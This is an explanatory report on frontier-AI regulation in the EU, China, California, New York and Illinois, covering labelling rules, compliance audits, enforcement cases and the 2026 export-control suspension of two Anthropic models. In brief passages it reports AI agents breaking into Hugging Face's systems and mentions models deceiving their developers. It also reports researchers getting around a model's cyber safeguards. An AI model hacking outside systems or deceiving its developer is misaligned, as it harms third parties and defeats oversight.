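A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it that summer, so it had to show compliance in other ways. Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. This makes the code stricter on external testing than any of the state laws, but it does not require bug bounties.

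The public may see less in Europe than in California, because signatories must give their full reports to the regulator but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Labelling laws

China has the most detailed labelling rules. Since 1 September 2025, a government regulation and a mandatory national standard have required services to add hidden metadata to AI-generated content and, in many cases, a visible or audible label. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell viewers what they find. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. Audits of Western platforms found that labels most often disappeared at the upload stage.

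California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August. Providers must add a hidden disclosure to the images, video and audio their systems generate, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. Until 30 September the act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. The amendment that postponed the act also required large platforms to show provenance data from 2027.

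The EU's marking duty also covers text. Indicator reports that 82 companies agreed to build a detector by signing a section of the EU's transparency code. Providers that did not sign must still make their output detectable in some way.

### Did companies write their own rules?

California's legislators openly drew on company practice. In SB 53 they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators repeated this almost word for word. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also used the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by Wiener's office. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

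On a favourable view, voluntary practice gave legislators a tested model. Several companies had already written frameworks and published system cards, so legislators knew that developers could do both without leaving the market. A law could extend the practices to companies that had avoided them and penalise those that broke their commitments. Compliance should also be cheap. Latham & Watkins expect that developers already complying in California and New York will need only modest changes to meet most of the Illinois requirements.

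Critics could use the same fact to argue that the laws demand too little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 required developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and describe it honestly. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stronger rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

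The critics are largely right about the content of the state laws. None of the three sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to pause, and legislators in California and New York removed audits or reduced penalties. But it is an exaggeration to say that companies wrote the rules. They had to accept duties to report incidents and internal risks, and the EU code and the Illinois audit requirement go beyond what most of them had done voluntarily.

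A more lasting problem is that the state laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so cautious lawyers have a reason to remove the precise ones. Regulators could counter this by rejecting frameworks that are too vague. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

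### The first tests of the laws

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of the first breach of SB 53. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI did not appear to have added. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. SB 53 turned what would have been a dispute about a voluntary promise into one that the attorney general could take to court. However, the case also shows that unclear wording in a framework can protect the developer that wrote it.

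In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. A "critical safety incident" under the law involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar incidents within days. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to make the law so narrow. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

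In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are allegations, and the courts will probably take a long time to decide them.

Two audits from August 2026 give a broader picture of early compliance. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of the training-data summaries that the EU requires. The lab judged that another 20 models should have had one. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many companies named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without specifying which version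 they had used. None listed the websites it had crawled itself. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

The figure of 20 is the lab's estimate, not a regulator's finding. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers may have missed others. It is also unclear when a related model needs its own summary. For example, the lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to publish a second one if Sol was built on Luna.

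Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detection tools at 13 companies whose estimated traffic exceeded the threshold in California's law. Seven did not appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a tool that identified every test image made by the company's own generator. The count covers only the law's first weeks and relies on outside traffic estimates. Indicator called the missing tools an apparent breach, since only a regulator or court can decide whether a company has broken the law.

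These results cannot show whether laws work better than pledges. The 16 signatories of the White House pledge scored 53% on average, but that study measured different companies, which had different duties and far more time to meet them. The audits do show that a legal duty does not quickly produce full compliance. Penalties may also matter. The duty to publish training-data summaries had existed for a year without fines, and the lab reported that many more companies had published one by the time enforcement began. But those companies may have planned all along to finish by that date.

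Adding penalties to the threshold model used earlier shows what a law could change. A company would keep a practice if

c < b + q·s·L + p·F

where p is the chance of a penalty and F is its cost to the company. Without a penalty, the tipping point in the earlier example was 50% of rivals. If p·F is 0.5, the tipping point falls to (2 − 1 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 4), or 25%. If p·F is more than 1, the company keeps the practice even if every rival drops it. A fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, so in the American states F may consist mostly of legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.

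### The order that suspended Fable 5

The US government has also intervened without relying on any of these AI laws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order that asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards.

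The ban extended to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

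Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said it had not received a detailed written justification.

The suspension ended abruptly when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

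Losing its two most advanced models for 18 days probably cost Anthropic far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. The government could also act within days, while a civil suit can take years. But developers can learn how to comply with SB 53 by reading it, whereas without a published standard for the Fable order, other companies cannot know which safeguards would spare them a similar suspension.
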